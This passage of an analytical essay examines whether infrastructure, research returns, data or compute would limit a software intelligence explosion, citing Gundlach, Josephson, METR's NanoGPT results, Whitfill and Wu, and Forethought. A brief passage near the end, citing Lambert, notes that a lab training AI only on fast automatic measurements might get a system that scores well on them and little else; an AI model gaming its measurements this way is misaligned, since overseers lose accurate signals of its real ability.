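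A fixed score has more effect on the direction of the search. Autoresearch looks for whatever helps most in five minutes on one machine, and ASI-Arch looks for designs that already beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters. Neither would keep an idea that does badly in a small test but well in a large one. How much this matters depends on whether the most valuable ideas follow this pattern.

### How much architecture matters

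*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tries to identify which inventions made language models more efficient to train. It measures each one by its compute-equivalent gain. A new method that matches an old one with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10.

Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2 each, and their effects overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvements raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. This was far below an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

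Scale explains much of the difference. A model's loss falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it, once the part that no model can remove has been subtracted. Suppose the old architecture's loss falls as C^−α and the new one's as C^−β, where C is compute. The compute-equivalent gain is then

gain = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain keeps growing. With an α that is two-thirds of β, for example, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the new architecture's advantage ten times as large.

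Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between the Transformer and the LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded it. They found almost none between early and modern Transformers. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave the following estimates:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
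| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On that scale, a single human invention accounts for nearly three-quarters of the explained progress. The estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer tested had only 29 million parameters. Even with that extrapolation, the total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, though better data may explain part of the gap. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as Transformers, so LSTMs may look worse than they should.

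Since 2019, changes to the model appear to have mattered less than changes to the data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares Transformers built to the public recipes of different years. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The models were small, and the article warns against concluding that architecture work was unimportant. Much of that work made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

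These results also affect estimates of how fast algorithms improve. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM. But the same models keep a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers, so they show no improvement relative to that baseline. The apparent progress comes from giving an old invention more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured gain.

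Without new chips, a software intelligence explosion would largely lose this source of progress. The common estimate that algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year could then be too high, and AI would have to invent new methods to sustain that rate.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances already help small models, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even do harm, until the model is large. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is compute-dependent. It seemed unimportant when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, because those models had memory to spare, but developers later used it in several large models.

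Josephson's team tested three compute-independent advances on a model with 165 million parameters and found a combined gain of about 3.5x. One of the three, the FlashAttention kernel, is an improvement to training software rather than to architecture. Published estimates of the gains from compute-dependent advances range from 10x to 50x or more, and Josephson estimates that these advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the Transformer and its derivatives, so his 99% figure, like Gundlach and colleagues' figure, depends heavily on one invention.

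If the next large gain is of this kind, automating design would make compute the limit. ASI-Arch used a small test to screen 1,773 candidate designs. Screening them all by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens would take 975 times as much computation, and those models would still be tiny by frontier standards.

Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world's compute can support fewer and fewer frontier-sized runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects but is still a lot of hardware.

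Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments give Davidson some support. They detected the Transformer's steeper curve using models small enough for a university to train. A system like ASI-Arch could similarly train each promising design at several small sizes and rank the designs by how fast they improve with size. It would then keep some designs that its current filter discards because they start badly.

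But extrapolation has also misled the whole field. In their 2020 scaling laws, OpenAI researchers recommended too little data for large models, partly because their experiments were too small. Correcting this two years later produced the 3.7-fold gain from better balance in the table above. Gundlach and colleagues also knew in advance which architecture had won. An AI searching among thousands of unfamiliar designs would face many more false leads and need larger tests to eliminate them.

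### A good place to start

Human design still doesn't look like a lasting constraint. AI systems can already propose architectures, write the code, train small versions and learn from the results, and they can rewrite most of their own scaffolds. They haven't yet produced anything like a successor to the Transformer, but the original ASI-Arch and Darwin Gödel Machine experiments used language models from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much more capable.

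The inherited designs also work well, which makes keeping them less of a drawback. An agent needed 80 rounds to match a human-written scaffold, and autoresearch found improvements worth 11%. An intelligence explosion could begin with the Transformer and hand-written scaffolds, which could be replaced whenever better designs were found.

The Transformer would hold back an intelligence explosion only if AI had used up the gains available within that architecture and couldn't find or confirm a better one. At that point, the compute to test new designs would be scarce, and ideas for them might be too. With the GPU time that Reflection used for Beam, a lab could repeat the whole ASI-Arch project about 160 times or train one new design at Beam's size.

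## Whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better, and whether data runs short

The infrastructure claim's fourth premise is that no other limit on an intelligence explosion takes effect sooner. Two other limits would remain even with perfect tools and protocols. New ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and AI may run short of useful data to learn from.

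### When better AI outruns harder problems

Most models of the first limit use an equation that the economist Charles Jones, who also made the weak-link argument, published in 1995 to describe technological progress. Ord explains how it applies to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then A rises at the rate

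dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers produce.

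With a fixed human workforce, percentage growth slows down for any β above zero. Full automation changes this because A then determines the size of the workforce. On a fixed stock of compute C, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) and so rises as AI improves if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so progress accelerates when r exceeds 1. If r is 1.5, doubling the cumulative research effort raises efficiency 2.8-fold, which gives the lab more than enough AI researchers to double the effort again in the same time. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, so the next doubling takes longer.

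Ord also uses r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the returns to research effort (λ/β) are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. Below, r always means λ/β.

The table shows how much difference r makes when β is 1 and the initial doubling time is six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace of AI software progress.

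| Returns to research effort | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 6 weeks | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings make AI software about a thousand times as efficient, so even an r of 0.8 leads to a great deal of progress in a decade. With an r of 1.5, the equation predicts that efficiency will reach infinity shortly after the tenth doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and thinks something outside the model must take over first, such as the time needed for each round of improvement. The result also depends on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt were A × log A, growth would keep accelerating, but efficiency would not reach infinity at any date.

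A low r also doesn't rule out a large one-time gain from automating research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's research. That would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands of people. Even if λ is only 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 32 times as fast for a while, provided they had enough compute for their experiments.

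### Estimates of the returns

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

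The uncertainty is large. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% probability that the true value for language models lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The 90% credible intervals for the other two fields both include values below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Language models use residual connections, an idea from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. The measure of output is no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume the rate was constant.

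They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models became about 3 times as efficient each year. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, yields an r of about 0.96. So changing the measure of effort cuts the estimate for language models from 1.9 to just under 1. The true value may be higher, because the second method leaves out academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly. But all these estimates could fall below 1 if a fixed supply of research compute holds back experiments.

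Chan and colleagues calculated what the paper-based estimates would mean after full automation if no other bottleneck emerged. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 17 months.

The value of λ is the weakest part of this calculation. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, as if extra researchers never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope only that the ratio λ/β is reliable. The next table keeps that ratio at 1.39 and varies λ.

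| λ | β | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ strongly affects how soon. A forecast of 18 months depends on having the right values for both. The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from automation, which would shorten all three times.

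Chan and colleagues list several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of what looks like software progress may have depended on bigger machines. The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, for example, grew with compute. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out gains from better scaffolds and from training after the initial stage, and including these would raise r.

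The model may also measure the wrong thing. Ord points out that it describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but they don't get smarter. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little impact on the world. Ord thinks the model gives something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably choose whichever mix of improvements helped most.

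Past progress in algorithms outside AI doesn't guarantee that r will stay high. Forethought cites an analysis of several decades of improvements on problems with very large datasets. Close to half the classes of algorithm barely improved, while around a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Language models are currently in the fast group. If further progress required a very different kind of AI, nobody could say in advance how fast it would improve.

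### The price of one more per cent

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, lets us look more closely at whether ideas get harder to find. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR (2026) estimated the human effort behind these records by interviewing two leading contributors and using a language model to assess the code. Since January 2025, each 1% gain has taken around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. That cost stayed about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's equation, a constant cost per 1% gain would put β close to zero and make r very large.

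METR doubts that this stability would last over a wider range, and the contest's history supports that doubt. The first 18 or so records cost only about $200 per 1%. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) found that just one of the first 20 records used a newly invented idea, compared with a third of those from January 2025 to March 2026. Early contributors mostly borrowed known techniques, so the $200 figure excludes the work of inventing them. Original changes took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as copied ones. If AI took over all of AI research, it would have to supply the original ideas as well.

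METR also ran six AI models on the contest, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four were more cost-effective than people up to budgets of $600 to $3,300. The agents improved early, then levelled off after gains worth one or two human contributions. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement and soon using them up.

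Prime Intellect reached a similar conclusion after about 10,000 runs on the same contest. Its agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. In the equation, however, L counts AI researchers as if they could do everything human researchers do. Agents with a narrower range run out of ideas sooner, so β is effectively higher for them.

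The limit may already have moved. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably. Agents' range was already widening with each generation in METR's test, where the newer models went well beyond the older ones.

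### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Suppose 100 agents each choose at random from 100 equally promising experiments. Together they will try only about 63, because many will choose the same ones. Software that gave each agent a different experiment would raise the number to 100, so the same agents would do about 1.6 times as much useful research. After that, adding agents would achieve nothing more until somebody thought of further experiments.

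Nathan Lambert expects labs to reach such a limit soon. In Interconnects, he writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. He thinks AI systems would soon have the same problem, since similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. The final bottleneck would be the intuition of the few best researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

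Part of this argument depends on people assigning the work, which they would no longer do under full automation. The agents' similarity is a more lasting problem. Trammell, whose model is described below, would agree, but he expects developers to eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticizes standard growth models for setting no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so that with enough researchers, progress in the models becomes arbitrarily fast. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

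Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. It is set by what he calls parallelisation technology, the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

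A simple version of this fits into Jones's equation. Suppose the number of agents that can usefully work together grows as A^θ, where θ is below 1. Progress then accelerates only if θ × r exceeds 1. If r is 1.39, θ must be above 0.72, so each doubling of AI efficiency must raise the number of useful agents by at least 65%.

Better coordination software could help meet this condition, so the limit is partly an infrastructure problem. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which let many agents share a project, as an example of parallelisation technology. METR saw a modest effect of this kind in the NanoGPT contest. When it gave agents tools for running experiments in parallel, they waited less and used up their inference budget about twice as fast. AIs doing research can also share code, experiment logs and even identical weights, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI research could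 bring a large one-time jump in coordination.

Coordination software can't start an experiment whose design depends on a result that isn't available yet, or supply ideas that the agents don't have. Where better software would help, the infrastructure claim's third premise looks weak, because a lab owns its coordination software and its agents can rewrite it. But hardly anyone has measured how fast such software improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and recording when they start to duplicate each other's work.

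### Gains lost on the way to the next model

Besides coordination, infrastructure also affects the condition for acceleration through the share of each potential gain that survives the development pipeline, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) represents as χ. An AI system's discovery doesn't help its successor if the discovery fails evaluation, waits indefinitely for human review or can't run safely. When λ and β are constant, Burtsev's condition reduces to χ × r > 1.

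With an r of 1.39, a pipeline that passed on less than 72% of each proportional gain would prevent acceleration, but with an r of 1.9 it could lose almost half of each gain without stopping acceleration. Infrastructure that only slows everything down doesn't affect this condition, because in Burtsev's basic model the overall speed of research doesn't determine whether gains build on each other. Human-built infrastructure could therefore prevent an explosion, but only if it keeps losing a substantial share of each gain and r is not far above 1.

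An estimate based on one lab alone may understate the feedback. Suppose χ × r is 0.7 for each of two labs, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. In Burtsev's model, neither lab could sustain an acceleration by itself, but together they reach 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

Any acceleration must also end eventually. In one version of the model, improvements get steadily harder as a research approach nears its limit. If the value starts at 2.5, it drops to 1 once AI is 60% of the way to that limit. A new approach could then move the limit further away.

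### Running short of data

Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Demonstrations by human experts could also become less useful once AI outperforms the experts.

Labs already rely on another source of data: models' own answers to mathematics and programming problems, which software filters to keep the correct ones. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Labs can therefore turn compute into data to some extent. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in Transformer, cites guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to produce data. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside.

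Automatic checking is much less useful where real-world results come slowly. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades, because safety limits how quickly developers can test them on real roads. Even a brilliant AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

Shortages like these would limit what AI can do in medicine or transport, but they wouldn't necessarily slow AI research. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, makes the more serious argument that AI research itself needs data that doesn't exist. Researchers have to judge which experiments to run, coordinate dozens of projects and manage huge computing clusters, and much of the knowledge they use is in their heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work.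 Even then, he argues, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt at using them would fail. He thinks delays of this kind could stretch an intelligence explosion over several more years.

Ho and Whitfill find it hard to tell from existing analyses how much of AI's past progress came from better data, and they propose experiments to find out. If most software progress came from data, an explosion would look less likely, though they add that AI could improve data too.

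Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits this work, and that going too fast produces "slop". His company sells that expertise, which gives him a reason to call it scarce, but his point is plausible because somebody has to know what good work looks like in a simulated workplace, even when AI writes the code. Training environments are also one of the better examples for the claim that human-engineered infrastructure would be a bottleneck, because people design them and AI training depends on them.

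Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that AI could learn to need far less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's self-driving cars needed, which implies that much more efficient learning is possible. Automated researchers would work on this problem. Davidson expects that a better learning method, once found, would carry over to other fields with a small amount of human data.

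AI research also has an unusually large supply of data. Agents can test a change, measure the result and learn from it, and AI companies have detailed records of their own work. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, so AI can learn at least some research judgement from existing data. Reed's TSMC example matters less here, because a software intelligence explosion doesn't require AI to make chips.

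Davidson's argument is weaker on timing, because the teenager example shows that efficient learning is possible but not that AI researchers would discover how to do it within months. Reed thinks automated researchers would be worst at finding new paradigms, and there are few past examples for them to learn from. Quick tests could also mislead them. Lambert notes that people don't always find a model with a better test score more useful, so a lab that trained its AI only on fast, automatic measurements might get a system that does well on those measurements and little else.

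Two researchers at METR (2026) count data among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, though they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Whether data becomes a bottleneck depends largely on whether AI research can advance through experiments that a computer scores within hours. If it can, a shortage of internet text would do little to slow the development loop. If the next major advance instead requires the judgement of a few hundred experienced researchers, data could limit progress long before compilers or protocols do.

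## Whether thinking can replace experiments

Even experiments that a computer can score within hours need chips. If AI takes over AI research, the number of researchers could grow a thousandfold almost overnight, while the stock of chips would need years to grow as much. Research compute, the computing power that runs experiments, is therefore the main alternative to infrastructure as the limit on an intelligence explosion.

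Researchers need experiments because theory rarely predicts whether a new training method will work. They have to write the code, train a model and compare it with one trained the old way. Then they have to repeat the test with larger models, since some methods help only at large scale and others stop working there. Epoch AI cites such tests as one reason most of the labs' compute spending goes to experiments.

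Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 GPUs for experiments, or 100 GPUs each. If a million AI researchers shared the same GPUs, each would get a tenth of one. They would have far more ideas, but the lab couldn't test any more of them than before. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which may have to come out of the same stock. The AI researchers could speed up research only by getting more out of each experiment.

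Better thinking could replace some experiments. If one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement, a researcher with perfect judgement could get the same results from a twentieth of the experiments. A researcher whose choices succeeded only twice as often, but who tested each idea with a tenth of the compute, would get 20 times as many improvements from the same chips. The dispute is about how large such savings can get before a lab needs more chips.

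### How labs divide their chips

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development compute went into the models they released. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from the amount of computation, typical rental prices and an assumed utilisation rate.

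| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough. MiniMax's share would fall to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and estimates of the cost of training one of those models run from $5 million to $51 million. But all three companies clearly spent several times as much on working out what to train as on the final training.

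A company can run fewer experiments if others have already run them. This may explain MiniMax's higher share, because a company behind the frontier can copy what works. But Z.ai is also behind, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI describes another strategy, in which labs with few chips try to compete with better-supplied labs by having better ideas. DeepSeek, for example, invented a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. So labs can have good ideas despite a shortage of chips, and the shortage may even encourage ideas that save compute.

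A lab can also increase the compute it uses for research. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models. If it had stopped serving customers and used those chips for research instead, its research compute would have risen by about two-thirds. Labs can buy more compute as well. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Having every AI chip in the world would therefore have given it seven to ten times as much compute, which is a large increase but much smaller than a thousandfold increase in researchers.

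### The formula and its ceilings

The weak-link formula that Jones and Tonetti use also has a version with two inputs instead of many tasks:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight a describes how much compute matters today compared with labour. The exponent ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ).

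K, L and Y are measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and only the compute term remains. The speed of progress then approaches a^(1/ρ) but never exceeds it, however many researchers the lab adds. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

The table uses a weight of 0.5 and shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows.

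| ρ | Elasticity | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

At ρ = −1, the formula is again Amdahl's law, with experiments in place of the slow tools and a as the tool share.

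Progress could still be rapid for a while under a ceiling on speed. Suppose the lab jumps straight to the ceiling, software efficiency currently doubles every six months, and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard (a β of 1 in Jones's equation). With a ceiling of 32, the lab would get five doublings in about eight months instead of the usual two and a half years, and growth would then fall back to today's rate. With a ceiling of 4, it would get two doublings in six and a half months instead of a year. The higher ceiling allows a short intelligence explosion, but the progress under the lower one would hardly count as an explosion.

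Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. With a weight of 0.5, these imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had argued that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall, using an elasticity of 0.7 estimated for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 6. But that estimate is for factory workers and machines, and AI research may not work the same way.

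### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They used the fact that computing power has become much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, the price should make little difference. Assuming that companies minimise their costs, the formula implies

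ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is their wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu could therefore read off σ as the slope of a line.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took employee numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the GPUs each company was probably using at the time.

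Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models and assumed that research compute was always a third of the total. The fraction came from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

On these data, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. By this estimate, thinking can easily replace compute, and there is no ceiling.

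Frontier models keep growing, and a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their estimate, replacing research compute with the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

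The result reverses because experiments get cheaper in one version and more expensive in the other. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth while frontier models come to need 100 times as much of it. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but an experiment at the frontier costs ten times as much. In both versions, companies spend a growing share of their money on compute. If experiments got cheaper, companies must have bought so many more that they were replacing labour with compute. If experiments got more expensive and companies kept paying for them, they presumably couldn't do without them.

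Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to correct for wages and compute influencing each other | 2.77 | 0.13 |

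They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the frontier version. But in the raw-compute version, changing how compute prices are calculated lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of 1 in their theory. In practice, an elasticity of 0.89 would be nearly as good for an explosion at first, since it implies a ceiling of over 300. Still, an estimate that falls by two-thirds after one change of method isn't precise enough to rely on.

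The frontier version has a worse problem because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same every year, so the data contain no case of a company running more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction has changed over time.

The fraction is also doubtful. For OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assume one dollar of research compute for every three dollars of training compute. Denain and Wu's figures for the same company and year imply about nine dollars of other R&D compute for every dollar of final training compute. Part of this 27-fold difference must come from definitions, since a company may count an abandoned training run as either training or research. A constant error wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity, but nobody outside the companies knows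 whether the error is constant.

The paper doesn't choose between the versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of frontier models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

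### What the elasticity decides

In Whitfill and Wu's theory, the condition for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If it is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

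If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but progress depends only partly on labour. The condition for an explosion becomes (1−a) × r > 1, where a is the weight on compute. If that weight is 0.5, r must exceed 2. If it is two-thirds, roughly compute's share of research spending, r must exceed 3. Either way, the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from counting research papers would be too low for an explosion, so compute can prevent one even without a hard ceiling.

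Forethought is more optimistic about this case and considers the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion at an elasticity of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives Forethought's range for r as 1 to 4. An r of 4 passes both tests, but an r of 1 passes neither.

All of these conditions assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency instead lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, research effort also doubles, whatever the value of ρ. The condition is again that r exceeds 1, and the ceiling disappears because the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't.

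One of Forethought's main arguments is that better software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. The reply is that researchers need experiments close to the frontier, and better software doesn't provide more of those. A lab that can do more with each chip will also train a more powerful frontier model, so the size of a useful experiment grows as fast as the lab's capacity. Whitfill and Wu make this assumption in their frontier version.

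But a lab could choose to hold its models' abilities constant for a while and train them with less and less compute. Its experiments and its AI researchers would then need less compute to run. The lab could later use these efficiency gains to train a much more powerful model. How long the gains could continue depends on how many improvements a lab can find without larger models.

### The case that thinking can stretch compute

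Forethought lists other reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research than in factories, in a note it describes as rough. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

The estimates also mostly cover short periods, and long-run estimates tend to be higher. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but over the years its owners can redesign production to suit the larger workforce. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. This is plausible for software, which includes most of a lab's research procedures, but reorganising wouldn't help with an experiment that has to occupy 10,000 GPUs for a month.

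Economists measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best rather than its median researcher. The median answer was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but research taste clearly matters when chips are scarce, because a researcher who chooses experiments well wastes less computing time.

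The argument that Forethought ranks highest is that AI researchers need only one good route to better AI, whereas the formula assumes that a shortage of either input holds up progress. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design more informative ones, improve scaffolds or have models produce their own training data. If one route needs too much compute, they can take another, so a compute shortage would stop an explosion only if it blocked every route that leads far enough.

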